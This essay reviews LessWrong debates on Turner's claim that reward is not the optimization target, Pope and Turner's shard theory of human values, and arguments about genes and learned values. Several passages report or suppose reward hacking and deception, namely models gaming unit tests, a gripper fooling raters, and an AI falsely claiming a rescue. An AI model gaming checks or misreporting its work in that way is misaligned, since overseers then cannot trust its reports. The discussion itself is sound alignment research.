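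Turner also denied that agents reliably maximize reward even in training, noting that they die in video games. Suppose AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft, could gain a million points through a glitch that takes 300 precise actions. It would almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so training would never reward it. He argued that to predict what training selects for, you have to know what the agent tries, so you still need to understand the mechanism.

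Another participant compared the problem to hiring a dogsitter. You can reject someone who steals from you during the interview, and people who steal in front of you probably also steal when you're out. But you can't directly select for what they do alone in your house. Similarly, training acts directly on behaviour in the situations it covers, and affects behaviour elsewhere only to the extent that the two are correlated.

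A commenter then argued that they usually do go together. Game-playing agents still score well from new starting positions, so a trained system might keep maximizing reward after training, or at least something highly correlated with it. Turner agreed that networks generalize but doubted that they generalize to reward in particular. He gave two probabilities:

- 2 to 5 percent that agents end up making decisions *primarily* on the basis of something tightly correlated with reward, such as the number in the reward register or an abstract representation of their past reward function
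- about 60 percent that agents end up making decisions *at least somewhat* on the basis of reward for its own sake, so that, other things being equal, they choose what leads to more of it

He thought people care about reward in the weaker sense, but said he was confused about human motivation and might easily change his mind. Going by his figures, which are informal guesses, he considered it more likely than not that trained agents would want reward to some extent, and very unlikely that they would want it above all.

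Turner and Chan agreed on more than their argument suggests. Chan expected reward hacking by default but didn't think it inevitable, and Turner agreed that people should consider it, though less than they had in the past. Neither the selection argument nor Turner's objections to it can produce a figure like 2 percent, which depends on facts about large networks that nobody in the thread had.

### The 2023 edit and agents that plan

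On 18 September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay "addresses the model-free policy gradient setting", including the algorithms PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free methods adjust behaviour directly from reward, whereas model-based methods learn or receive a model of how the world responds and use it to compare possible actions before taking one. The note matters because a machine could most easily aim at reward when planning, by predicting which plan will bring the most.

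It also fits poorly with the rest of the essay, which still includes Turner's 2022 statement that he started with model-free methods but had considered a few model-based ones and thought the key lessons applied in general. He made an exception for his claim about what reward is, which he thought should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates.

Critics had been asking for a narrower claim for some time. In the original thread, Byrnes said he would have limited the post to a specific class of algorithms, though he had model-based ones in mind, and would have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a LessWrong post of May 2023, similarly proposed saying that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily give you a system that acts to maximize the reward function.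 Criticism may well have prompted Turner's note, but he gave no reason for it and thanked no one. He did explain the November 2022 edit, saying in the thread what had changed his mind.

In October 2024 a LessWrong user asked when reward is ever the optimization target. In the debate that followed, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, complained that people discuss PPO as if it were the only kind of reinforcement learning and treat planning systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, as an annoying exception. He saw model-free learning as only the first step, a fallback for when you can't yet do anything smarter. People plan, reason and search, he argued, and a superintelligence surely would too. If the claim doesn't cover systems that do this, it leaves out the ones people worry about most.

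This is a strong objection to the scope of the essay, but planning with a model doesn't always mean planning for reward. AlphaZero can't search every game to the end, so it judges most positions with a learned value function, which estimates how well the game will turn out. Byrnes has argued that such a system is trying to maximize this learned estimate, not the reward. In chess the two should be close, since the rules determine who won and the program can play itself millions of times. But no reward function can score an AI's vague idea for a new microscope in advance, and the AI can't try everything, so its learned values may continue to differ greatly from reward.

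Cannell answered a similar defence in 2022 by saying that a value function can diverge from reward in principle, but that this doesn't establish how often it will. In EfficientZero, planning finds the high-reward route and the update then passes that value back, which realigns the value function with reward. Gwern and Cannell therefore have the stronger argument for planners in worlds they can simulate well, but the question is unsettled for agents in the open world.

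Gwern also granted that a model-free method may train something that optimizes reward, and that a model-based method may train something that doesn't. A network trained with PPO can learn to plan internally, or in writing if it is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The 2023 note clarifies which training method Turner had in mind, but a policy trained that way could still learn to plan for reward.

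### Reward hacking in 2025 and after

By 2025 language models were getting good scores without doing the work. Olli Järviniemi, who had once ranked Turner's essay among the best of its year in a LessWrong review, cited Claude Sonnet 3.7's hacking of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) as a real example of reward-seeking.

Järviniemi had earlier retracted his review because, he explained, he felt unsure about the details of the algorithms and was conforming to people who disagreed with Turner. He now restored it with a clarification. He considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely and thought models might turn out to be well described as optimizing a lot for reward, but he still agreed that this isn't true by definition. His unusually frank account shows how social pressure can affect a review, and is a reason not to read too much into endorsements or their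 withdrawal.

Turner responded to the evidence from reward hacking in a December 2025 essay. He said his original claim was about motives directed at the reward signal itself. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass the tests has found an unintended solution, but it may only have learned to make tests pass. A model that reasons about the grader might be thinking about reward because that helps it achieve some other goal, or because it values reward for its own sake, and Turner argued that its written chain of thought can't strictly distinguish these. He called for more careful tests of what models primarily pursue.

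He is right that the behaviour fits several motives. But his 2022 definition was about choices, and it explicitly covered agents with no representation of reward. A model would meet it if it reliably preferred getting a passing grade without doing the task to doing the task and getting a failing grade, whatever its reasoning. Test hacking doesn't quite test this, because an honest solution would usually have passed too, if the model could find one. A fair test would have to make honest work score badly, tell the model so, and see what it does.

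Language models also differ from the robot in a way that counts against the forecast. The robot had no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. A language model is pretrained on text about rewards, graders and cheating, so "the grader will check for this" is a thought it can have when reinforcement learning begins. If that thought helps it earn reward, credit assignment can strengthen it, as Turner described for the diner who thinks about reward circuitry. He had noted in 2022 that pretraining changes the initial computations in a way he hadn't tried to analyse.

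In the review where he described Bengio's talk, he also said he had become less attached to predicting which shards would form and making sure they didn't care about reward. He had come to expect that the most important AIs would be language models with tools and supporting software, and that the models themselves would not be agents in the relevant sense.

In early 2026 LessWrong authors were still working on the problem. One proposed toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking, and another extended the threat to a broader class of "fitness-seekers". They treated reward-seeking as something that may appear under some conditions and not others. Asking when it appears is more useful than asking whether reward is the target in general. Examples of models reasoning about their graders make it more likely that reward is the target for some systems, but they don't establish that any model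 values reward above everything else.

Turner's essay claims that training a policy with reward does not, by itself, make the policy pursue reward. That claim has held up. Nobody in the thread refuted it, and several critics said they had always believed it. His forecast that reward won't be the primary motive of advanced agents is still a guess, and a weaker one for language models and planners than for the robot with the trash can.

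## The September 2022 post and its readers' questions

Pope and Turner published "The shard theory of human values" on 3 September 2022, giving "shard theory" the public definition it had lacked while drafts were circulating. The series listing by Pope and colleagues showed the post with 261 karma and 67 comments in late 2025. The post tries to explain what learning does, at least in people, while Turner's essay on reward is mostly about what training does not do to a learner.

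The post's thesis is that human values are collections of heuristics that become active in certain contexts, shaped by simple inborn reward circuitry. The authors use "value" for any contextual influence on decisions, so a liking for donuts counts as one. Since few people would list donuts among their values, the authors prefer the term "donut shard".

### Three assumptions about the brain

One of the post's assumptions is Byrnes's idea that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning here that its local wiring starts out more or less random. The post concludes from this that genes can't write values directly into the cortex. A separate post makes that argument, which has its own critics.

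They also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning, which means that it constantly predicts what it will sense or think next and corrects itself using what actually happens, so it needs no teacher. The predictions range from whether a cell in the visual cortex will detect an edge to whether you're about to recognize your friend Bill. They think this process builds the world model, the brain's internal representation of how things are and what will happen next.

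Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, with inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain supplying the reward. They don't commit to a particular algorithm, partly because they had trouble specifying one that neurons could plausibly run.

"Context" here means mental context. A circuit responds to the signals that reach it from elsewhere in the brain, so a thought about juice could activate a juice shard even with no juice in the room.

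Foster wrote the appendix that cites neuroscience research to support the three assumptions, which is at least part of why he is one of the series' four authors.

### The baby and the juice pouch

In the post's main example, genes provide a circuit that gives reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the body is hungry. A baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the sip, and after some repetition the baby reflexively moves her arm towards any pouch in the middle of her visual field. She can't yet look for juice, because if the pouch is behind her, nothing she sees will trigger the reflex.

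Meanwhile, the baby learns through prediction to model the world, and eventually her model can represent a juice pouch that is out of sight. She happens to turn around while her model represents juice behind her. Her existing reflex to grab the juice fires, she drinks, and the reward strengthens turning as well as grabbing. Her model of the room can now trigger turning around even when she can't see the juice. As this process repeats, more heuristics become attached to her concept of juice. The post calls the whole set the juice shard and its components subshards.

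Planning develops the same way. The baby's predictive machinery already estimates what a movement will do, so she can learn a heuristic such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it". By now she has other shards too, perhaps one for a friendly adult. If the shards took turns controlling her, she might go back and forth between the adult and the juice without reaching either, and the authors expect learning to penalize this. They describe shards as settling on one coherent plan by bidding. The juice shard makes plans that lead to juice more likely, and may make plans without juice less likely.

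The post gives no formula for a bid, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose the juice shard bids one point for each pouch the world model predicts the person will drink this week. An ordinary week gets ten points. A week with an electrode in the sugar circuit would bring much more reward but might get only two points, because someone who can stimulate the circuit directly has less reason to drink juice. The shard therefore bids against the electrode, and it bids more strongly the better the world model predicts the effects of wireheading.

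A shard that bid for predicted reward would choose the electrode. The authors think the baby is unlikely to develop such a shard here because, as Turner argued in July, the thoughts that led to the sip were about the pouch, not reward. They accept that shards for pleasure can form, and think this might be part of the reason people seem to value rewarding experiences for their own sake.

They use the same reasoning to explain why people resist some changes to their values. If a pill would make you 10 percent more comfortable with murder, your world model predicts more murder in the futures where you take it, so your present shards bid against those futures.

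Juice is an unusually easy case because taste buds can detect sugar. The post also describes a harder one, in which you send a drunk text message and are later embarrassed. Embarrassment seems to act as a penalty, but genes can't contain a detector for regrettable text messages, and the post says "we don't really understand how that works yet". Most of what people ordinarily call values, such as loyalty or fairness, seems closer to the text message case. The post also postpones discussing moral reasoning, values absorbed from culture, and things that become rewarding because they have often accompanied reward. It therefore gives a plausible mechanism for a simple preference and a reason to hope that a similar mechanism explains the rest.

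### Whether shards are subagents

Talk of bidding suggests a committee of small people inside the head, a reading the authors try to prevent in an appendix. Shards range from reflexes to influences that can plan and reflect, but the authors estimate that most are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. They don't think shards have world models or mental workspaces of their own. A shard needn't have a single aim. "Family shard", for example, is just a name for influences that grew out of similar past rewards. Part of someone's family shard may steer towards the family being happy and another part towards making their mother proud, and these can conflict.

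A reader suggested that a complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for earning money on the stock market, would be an agent by some definition. One author replied that even the most advanced shards probably wouldn't have private world models that they could consult in relative isolation. The author added that the passage was meant to stop readers imagining "a bunch of homunculi" and perhaps should have just said that. The author also admitted having too little evidence about advanced shards for such stories to be more than speculation. The reply clarified the claim but also weakened it to a guess about one kind of separateness, whether shards have their own world models.

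Another reader challenged the guess. Some forms of therapy encourage people to address different "parts" of themselves, and these parts seem to have at least partly separate models of the world. People also recall unhappy events more easily when they are upset. The reader proposed that each memory used in a decision is a miniature world model. The memory that juice tasted sweet, for instance, contains nothing about adults who expect to hear "thank you". If that is right, a shard may be little more than a small world model that influences behaviour.

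No author seems to have replied, though the answer could matter to anyone who wants to change a shard. If shards share one world model, then when a person learns that juice is bad for their teeth, that fact should be available to every shard. If there are many small world models instead, the fact might reach the health shard without changing the juice shard.

### Nearby children and money tomorrow

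The second half of the post applies the theory to adults. One example is the philosopher Peter Singer's thought experiment in which someone passes a drowning child and could save the child but would ruin their shoes. The authors assume most people would save the child, though they looked briefly for a citation and didn't find one. Few of those people donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

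To explain this, the authors suggest that an inborn circuit may give reward at the sight of a smile, and that people may have an inborn tendency to look at things with large eyes. Helping children face to face then brings smiles and reward, and the shard that grows from this activates more strongly when a child is in view than when a person just knows that the child exists. The authors explain in a similar way why people don't offer a thousand times as much to save a thousand children. Past rewards came mostly from helping one person at a time.

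CHAI's example of a friend's smile relies on the same mechanism as the smile detector, which is only a placeholder. In a footnote to the post, the authors say they think the actual rewards of friendship work differently.

The explanation gets the direction of the effect right, but so do several others. For example, someone beside the water can see that the child needs help, can be fairly sure the help will work, and may be the only person there. One reader complained that the post's examples ignored people's general ability to think, and asked whether an adult without the smile detector, or without the relevant childhood experiences, really wouldn't care about a drowning child. The reader also asked for comparisons with rival explanations, which the post rarely makes. An answer in a later LessWrong discussion, *What should we think about shard theory*, called shard theory a better theory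 of animals than of adult human motivation.

Emergency dispatchers could provide the kind of comparison the reader wanted. They have spent years being rewarded for helping strangers over the phone. If shard theory is right, they should be more moved by distant strangers than other people with the same knowledge and responsibility are.

The post illustrates time inconsistency with a choice between $500 today and $505 tomorrow. Many people take the $500. But if the choice is between $500 in 365 days and $505 in 366, they tend to wait the extra day. Economists' standard model can't produce this reversal, because each day of delay multiplies the value of money by the same fraction, δ. You wait until tomorrow if 505δ is more than 500, which means δ is above about 0.990. For the later pair, you wait if 505δ³⁶⁶ is more than 500δ³⁶⁵, and dividing both sides by δ³⁶⁵ gives the same condition.

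The authors suggest that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards. They concede that a full explanation would have to say why, and that they have no satisfying account of this. Without one, their explanation mostly redescribes the result. Their example of the person who avoids the sweets aisle is stronger, because a shard that can plan keeps another shard from becoming fully active. But like Udell's example of the person who avoids bars, it also fits ordinary ideas about temptation.

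A reader offered a simpler explanation, without shards, for why people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow but reverse that preference when both payments are about a year away. People have learned that promises sometimes fail, so cake on the table is worth more than slightly better cake promised for tomorrow's office party. If any delayed payment has a 5 percent chance of never arriving, $505 tomorrow is worth about $480, which is less than $500 today. When both payments are about a year away, both carry the risk, so the comparison is $475 against about $480, and the later payment is worth more.

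The author who replied instead corrected the reader's description of shards as predictions of reward, explaining that past reward shapes shards but they usually don't predict it. The reader then worked out a consequence, using the example of someone who learns that mouth surgery has spoiled the taste of cake for them. If their wish for cake were a prediction of reward, it should disappear at once. If it is a shard, they should go on wanting cake when they see it, until enough disappointing slices have weakened the shard. Ordinary accounts of habit would predict this too, but it is a sharper test than most in the post.

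### What the theory excludes

The authors anticipated the objection that shards could explain anything. They asked readers to consider an invented claim that people reliably become timid and easier to sell to when surrounded by tall sunflowers. Past rewards may have taught people to enjoy sunflowers, but nothing in ordinary life would have linked the flowers to timidity. The theory therefore predicts that the effect doesn't exist.

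The reader who had asked about drowning children wasn't convinced. They suggested that sunflowers might activate a shard that makes people more timid in nature, because sunflowers resemble other pleasant things, such as calm countryside and places that aren't school or work. Asked how such a history would create timidity, the reader said only that such a shard seemed possible. The post's argument is stronger, because its example was an effect that people show *reliably*. One person might have a strange history with sunflowers, but a general effect would need a history that most people share. Still, nobody believed in the effect that the example rules out. The theory would get more credit for ruling out an effect that a rival theory predicts.

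The post uses shard theory to explain the sunk cost fallacy, people's tendency to persist with something because of what they have already put into it. While writing, the authors found a study of sunk costs in pigeons that seemed to contradict this explanation in one condition of its fourth experiment. To their credit, they reported it. They said in defence that the literature on biases is so large and varied that probably no theory fits all of it, and that they might have applied shard theory wrongly in this case.

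Either could be true, but the second is uncomfortable because the people who knew the theory best couldn't be sure what it implied for a pigeon in a controlled experiment. The pigeon should be an easier subject than a human shopper, since researchers control most of what it is rewarded for.

Another commenter asked for falsifiable predictions. The reply was that the theory is "best falsified via its assumptions". If the brain didn't do reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built most human motives as separate modules, the theory would fail or explain little. Experiments on shards themselves would be harder, because a person's shards depend sensitively on the person's entire history of rewards. The reply included a concession that the theory doesn't rule out wide ranges of values or actions.

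This is candid, but all three assumptions could be true even if the brain combined their results in some way that doesn't look like bidding shards. Testing the assumptions can therefore refute the theory but can't do much to support the part specific to it. Filan introduced shard theory on AXRP as "a perspective on AI alignment", which seems about right for the post as it stood in 2022.

One reader asked how simple reward circuitry could produce romantic jealousy. The reply began with "I don't know", followed by guesses about imitation and the fear of ending up alone. In a thread about inborn behaviour, a reply acknowledged that maternal care and salt appetite in rats are some evidence against the theory.

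More often, though, readers thought the theory fitted the examples they raised. One used it to explain why grief returns in pangs, saying that a dead spouse features in many shards and each has to adjust separately. Another saw depressed people's choice of sad music as an example of shards that keep themselves going. One commenter took the ease of such explanations as a strong sign that the theory was valid. It may equally be a sign that the theory is loose, since nobody in these exchanges named an observation about grief or depression that would have counted against it.

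### Roger's question

Fabien Roger asked what shards add to a standard picture from machine learning. He compared the post's model to a simplified version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which one part of the network encodes the situation, another chooses actions, and a value network estimates how good the situation is. Shard theory seemed to him to replace the value network with a bunch of shards. But he expected AlphaGo's value network to depend heavily on context too, because neural networks often learn context-dependent things. He therefore asked whether sharding was a way for people to describe such networks or a claim that some networks have shards and others don't. He suggested that different parts of the value network might not easily reflect on each other, but thought this a weak prediction, since people don't do much of that either.

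It is probably the most important question in the thread, and it seems to have gone unanswered, though the post contains material for a reply. A value network gives each position a score, whereas shards also influence which plans a person thinks of. The authors suspected that human planning is a quick search guided by shards rather than a systematic comparison of options. On that view, someone might never consider a plan they would have rated highly. But a network that proposes actions can also miss such plans, and AlphaGo has that kind of network as well as a value network.

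A stronger answer would describe the inside of the network. If shards are real components, it should be possible to weaken one and leave the others largely intact, whereas if "shard" is only a convenient description, trying to remove someone's interest in juice might disturb many unrelated preferences. Another reader raised similar questions, asking how many neurons a shard has, whether the number changes, and whether training ever reassigns neurons from one shard to another. That reader hoped somebody would work out the mathematics of shards, since precise predictions would probably have to come from it.

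In a later comment under *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, Turner separated shard theory as an account of human values from shard theory as applied to AI, a distinction that bears on Roger's question. He said that the claim about reward doesn't necessarily predict anything about modular, contextual influences inside a trained network. He is right, because a network could be indifferent to reward and still have no identifiable parts that bid. Evidence for the July essay therefore can't be counted as evidence for shards.

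### Training on human feedback

The longest exchange in the thread was about what the theory implied for AI, which the authors had deliberately left out of the post. A reader argued that the theory resembled reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. A well-known weakness of RLHF is that a model can earn a good rating by only appearing to behave well. The reader mentioned a robot hand that appeared to pick up an object but had only moved in front of the camera, and asked why shards wouldn't grow around tricks like this.

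The authors' side replied that if shard theory is true, people get their values from a process like RLHF, and that process is the only one known to have produced human-compatible values. Anyone who thinks RLHF must fail in AI therefore has to explain why something similar works in people. There could be a good explanation, such as differences in what brains and artificial networks learn easily.

When challenged to give a human example, the reader described a programmer who mentions a possible security problem, alarms the users, and learns to keep quiet next time. The shard theorist agreed that this was one factor pushing towards deception but called the reader's general conclusion much too broad. The theorist argued that people face many such pressures and most are still reasonably honest, so the next step should be to compare the predicted amount of deception with the observed amount. The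 theorist had made this comparison before and had come to think alignment was less difficult as a result.

The two sides also disagreed about what a mistaken reward strengthens. Suppose an AI falsely says it saved someone's life, and the overseer believes it and rewards the AI. The shard theorist pointed out that the reward strengthens whatever computation produced the statement. That computation might have been a wish for approval, or just a habit of repeating the sort of sentence people write, rather than an intention to deceive. The reader had already said that the reward didn't have to strengthen deception in general, and worried that the AI would go on making false claims, whatever its motive.

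The shard theorist replied that people would find out about the false claims and stop rewarding them. They probably would for a false report of a rescue, but the reader had also raised tasks too big for people to check, such as engineering plans in which a model has learned to make the harmful pollution less obvious. The gripper and the coding models that gamed their tests in 2025 are simpler versions of the same problem. The shard theorist had a fair point about motives, but it doesn't help an overseer who can't tell which reports are true. The exchange clarified the theory's account of credit assignment but didn't resolve the reader's practical question.

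### Who keeps people honest

The same reader had first raised a related objection. People with shards may be safe to live with, the reader argued, because society gives them feedback they can't ignore, which encourages cooperative shards to grow, but a much more powerful being could ignore that feedback.

One reply argued that the imbalance of power favours the developers because they choose what the AI is trained on, and that someone with complete control over your reward circuitry would have a massive advantage over you. Another said that other people's reactions matter because they cause reinforcement events in the brain, whether or not those people are your equals, and that developers can try to supply good reinforcement events directly. These arguments work as an account of training, but they explain less about what happens afterwards, when an AI may be acting in the world and its developers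 may no longer control its reinforcement.

A third commenter disagreed with both sides, pointing out that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else and get similar feedback, but don't end up caring about other people. The commenter concluded that innate reward must matter a lot, and said that nobody knows what it consists of. The commenter would withhold judgment until somebody said exactly what the rewards for an AI should be, and the reader who had started the discussion agreed.

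This seems the strongest criticism in the exchange, because the post has the same gap. It describes a reward circuit for sugar but not the one behind embarrassment, and training a considerate machine would require understanding the second kind. The theory suggests that finding the right rewards would be enough, but it gives little indication of which rewards those are.

In a separate long comment, a reader asked why people without real concern for others so rarely manage to fake it perfectly. The reader thought humans had evolved among judges about as clever as themselves, which made good character hard enough to fake that it was worth actually having. If so, an AI much cleverer than its judges would lack the condition that makes people trustworthy, which supports the original objection. The reader also knew people who would probably fund such research. In a warm but brief reply, the respondent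 called the points reasonable, passed on the offer, and warned that analogies with evolution easily go astray. As far as the thread shows, nothing more came of it.

### The name

LessWrong's moderators curated the post. In their notice, they called it "big if true" and praised its depth and detail, but left open whether all the details were correct. They also feared that shard theory was getting "a bit too much popularity from the coolness of the name".

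Turner explained in the thread that he had suggested the name to Pope after concluding that human values are context-dependent influences on decisions. He took the word from Yudkowsky's essay "Thou Art Godshatter", which contains the phrase "shard of desire", and denied the running joke that they had chosen it because it sounded good. He also liked the comparison with crystals, which grow under the right conditions and have facets that look different from different sides. A shard is also a rigid piece of something larger.

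The curator's worry was reasonable. The theory does include some of what the crystal image implies, such as growth through repeated reward. But the image also implies rigidity and clean edges, which are empirical claims about how values are stored, and the post has no evidence for them. A reader who learns the name first may assume that a network contains separate pieces, which is what Roger was asking about.

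### What the thread changed

The post's text seems not to have changed in response to the comments. It appears to have no dated corrections, whereas Turner's essay on reward has two. The introduction still denies that values are the product of "hack after evolutionary hack", which one reader found ambiguous. The denial could mean that evolution provided only a general learning algorithm, or that it also added some nudges, such as towards friendship and away from disgusting things. The reader guessed the second, and the reply called this "an excellent guess and correct". This clarification is important because the first reading is a much bolder theory, but people who read only the post won't see it.

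The authors also explained private world models, and the difference between a shard and a prediction of reward, better in comments than in the post, without giving up any main claim. They responded to questions about AI and abstract moral values by promising future posts.

The criticism that shaped the text probably came before publication. The post thanks six people, including Byrnes and Udell, for feedback on the final version and says that many more commented on an earlier one, but it doesn't say what changed as a result. By September the authors may already have dealt with the objections they found easiest to accept. In the comments, at least one reader linked to a full-length critique, dated 20 October 2022, which argued from behaviour genetics that shard theory had underestimated how much of their values people inherit.

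## Genes and learned values

The critique from behaviour genetics attacked shard theory's premise that genes shape adult values only indirectly, through learning. Turner had argued for this premise in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* on 7 July 2022, a week before the first post in the series. He wrote that he wouldn't have had the insight without several discussions with Pope, so this idea too seems to have come from conversation.

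### A concept with no fixed address

Turner first considers engineers who want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn the concept of a tree during training. They can't write code in advance that reads the concept from the network, because they don't know which part will hold it or in what form. Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle, which he calls information inaccessibility. A person's concept of death forms after birth, in a cortex whose fine wiring starts out more or less random, so there is no fixed place where genes could connect it to fear. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person.

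Cells in the retina sit in predictable places, so genes could build a detector for cute faces, connect it to those cells and have it trigger reward. But Turner rules out an inborn circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. For the same reason, he rules out inborn detectors for thoughts about cheating on a partner, sunk costs or someone else's higher status. He had assumed that evolution supplied such things, so he now had to ask where biases come from and why most people care about each other.

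According to an appendix, at least one of these must be true:

- There is a way round the obstacle that AI developers could also use, and evolution produced it.
- Evolution produced a way round it that developers can't copy.
- Genes can't refer directly to most of the interesting things people think about.

Turner believed the third. It would mean that people come to care about their families without an inborn circuit that locates the concept of family. Developers might then be able to shape an AI's values without first finding the right concepts inside it.

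He considered one possible objection, that the concept of a person might always form in the same position relative to the brain's edge detectors, so a circuit could check that spot. But people blind from birth develop very different functional areas and still care about others. A commenter replied that a different overall layout doesn't show that this particular concept has moved. That seems right, so the evidence from blind people makes such a circuit less likely but doesn't exclude it.

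One supporter cited a 1966 study of the Müller-Lyer illusion as evidence that learning shapes more of the mind than people assume. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than another before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari didn't see the illusion at all. Upbringing apparently affects even basic perception, though perceiving line lengths is very different from holding a value.

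### Crude detectors that guide learning

Several commenters under *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* thought genes could pick out a learned concept without specifying where in the brain it is stored. One called the method proxy matching. For example, a newly hatched chick has a crude circuit that responds to large moving things that stay nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so the circuit can pick out the right concept while the chick's brain is still forming it. Later the chick follows only its parents. Because the circuit responds only to these rough cues, a chick that meets a human or a glider at the critical time may follow that instead.

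The commenter extended this to jealousy. Some inborn circuits would attach attraction to a particular person. Others, which respond to gaze, smiles and touching, would then help pick out the idea that this person is attracted to somebody else.

In reply to a similar suggestion, Turner said that imprinting works on things the senses detect directly, so the concepts involved were always accessible. He couldn't think of a proxy for something like being cheated that was reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Pope agreed that genes can guide learning through the senses.

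The commenter they were answering then distinguished two ways this could happen. An inborn detector might trigger reward, and the animal would then learn whatever concepts help it get more. Or the detector's signal might attach to the learned concept itself, which would then feed into other inborn circuits. The commenter expected that both happen, and neither author seems to have replied. Shard theory needs the first to account for most cases. If the second is common, genes do end up connected to learned concepts, even though they could not specify in advance where in the brain those concepts would be.

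Another commenter, addressed in the thread as Jan, argued that the second kind of connection is everywhere. Organisms sought food and avoided danger long before they had a cortex, using chemical and bodily control systems. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from those older systems about the state of the body. Seeing a lion sets off a bodily reaction, which the cortex senses, and this ties the learned concept of a lion to the older systems that produce fear. The person who replied, apparently Turner, accepted much of this but didn't see how it made love for family any easier to produce.

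The commenter also proposed that genes could define a concept by examples. To find the brain's tree concept, a circuit would need only a few compressed images of trees and a way to find the neuron that responds most strongly to them. Death could be defined as whatever follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Someone on the authors' side replied that children often have to be told that death is bad, and that people can work out that dying would prevent them from getting everything else they want. The commenter conceded that fear of death might come from other fears but thought some of those were abstract too.

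Richard Ngo found the essay's language too strong. He wrote that one person might call a method roundabout while another calls it direct specification, and that he couldn't tell whether he disagreed with the claim or only with its presentation. Turner kept the title and offered to talk. After a conversation with Ngo, Turner raised his estimate of the probability that genes access several interesting mental events from 4 to 8 percent.

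On 29 August he lowered it from 8 to 3 percent, partly because of a dispute from the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had held that chicks are born with a tendency to peck. Daniel Lehrman answered that pecking arises from movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate doesn't explain how it develops. The revision cuts the odds by nearly a factor of three, which is a large change to base even partly on pecking, since pecking is a movement and needn't involve any concept.

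### Miller's evidence

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory had reinvented a "blank slate" view of people, in which evolution provides a few simple rewards and experience shapes the rest. Miller, who was outside this circle, is a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico and had worked on neural networks and evolutionary robotics in the 1990s. His evidence came from behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences account for differences between individuals.

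The field's main measure is heritability, defined as V_G / V_P, where V_P is the variation in a trait across a population and V_G is the part associated with genetic differences. The classic way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. If scores on a trait correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.5. That accounts for all the resemblance between the identical twins, leaving none to attribute to the home they shared. The calculation assumes, among other things, that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments.

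Miller's main figures were:

- 0.49 on average across 17,804 human traits, from a 2015 meta-analysis covering more than 14 million twin pairs
- about 0.40 for political values, from a 2021 review
- about 0.40 for the five main personality traits, from a meta-analysis of 134 studies
- about 0.20 for intelligence in infancy, rising to about 0.80 in adulthood
- 0.24 on average for animal behaviour, from 476 estimates

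He also cited studies that search the whole genome for variants associated with a trait, but he agreed with the commenter tailcalled that no good ones existed yet for political, religious or moral values.

In most of this research, the home that siblings share has little lasting effect. As tailcalled pointed out, culture could still have a large effect. Researchers usually study people within one culture, so their results can't show how that culture affects the values of everyone in it.

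Miller thought Turner had misunderstood evolution. He wrote that gene variants spread when they build a better adaptation, so genes never need to "scan" the finished one. If Turner's argument were sound, it would also show that genes can't build a heart or a retina.

The comparison with hearts doesn't address the obstacle Turner had in mind, because building a heart doesn't require locating a concept that the person will form years later. Pope replied that Turner's argument limits how an inborn circuit can interact with a learned world model, just as chemistry limits what can happen inside a cell without making cells impossible. He was surprised by the blank slate charge. He hadn't studied behaviour genetics much, but his rough guess was that genes explain about 50 percent of the variance in a given trait, including values, which is almost exactly Miller's average.

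### Inherited settings and local randomness

GeneSmith had already raised heritability in a comment on the September post. Turner replied that mathematical skill is heritable even though our ancestors were hardly selected for it. He suggested that people inherit different learning settings, such as how quickly a region adjusts, in the parts of the brain that usually end up doing mathematics. They might also inherit different tendencies in how neurons first connect. Neither would require a gene that encodes mathematics.

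Miller had also cited brain imaging that found genetic influence on structure throughout the cortex, and thought this contradicted the assumption that the cortex starts out locally random. Byrnes, whose work the assumption came from, replied that it applied only to local structure, and that he thought the large-scale wiring of the cortex was mostly or entirely innate. Similarly, engineers decide which layers of an image-recognition network connect to which, but the strengths of the connections start out random and the network still has to learn what a dog looks like. Pope added that there are different ways of choosing random starting values, and that genes could affect which one a brain region uses. Miller's evidence shows that genes influence the cortex, but not that they write particular concepts into it.

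Pope also went too far when he argued that most of the brain must be learned because the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. That is at most 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses one by one. But as a commenter objected, a short program can generate a very large structure, so the genome could still encode a compact rule that produces an elaborate circuit.

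### What heritability can test

Even perfect heritability figures would provide little evidence about Turner's claim of information inaccessibility. In the July thread, a commenter had described the brain as a function f(g, e) of the genome g and the environment e. Turner's claim is about what happens inside f, while heritability measures how much a trait varies with g across the environments a population happens to have.

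If inherited differences in sensitivity to sugar accounted for half the variation in how much adults like juice, and chance experiences accounted for the other half, identical twins' liking for juice would correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at about 0.25. A twin study would then report a heritability of 0.5, even though no gene refers to juice and every juice shard is learned.

Moore and Shenk (2016) point out that the heritability equation describes variation across individuals, not causes within an individual. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*, deny that heritability even measures the variance explained by genetic variance. The weaker claim is enough to raise a difficulty for Miller, who himself wrote that behaviour genetics was "not about explaining the causal, mechanistic development of traits".

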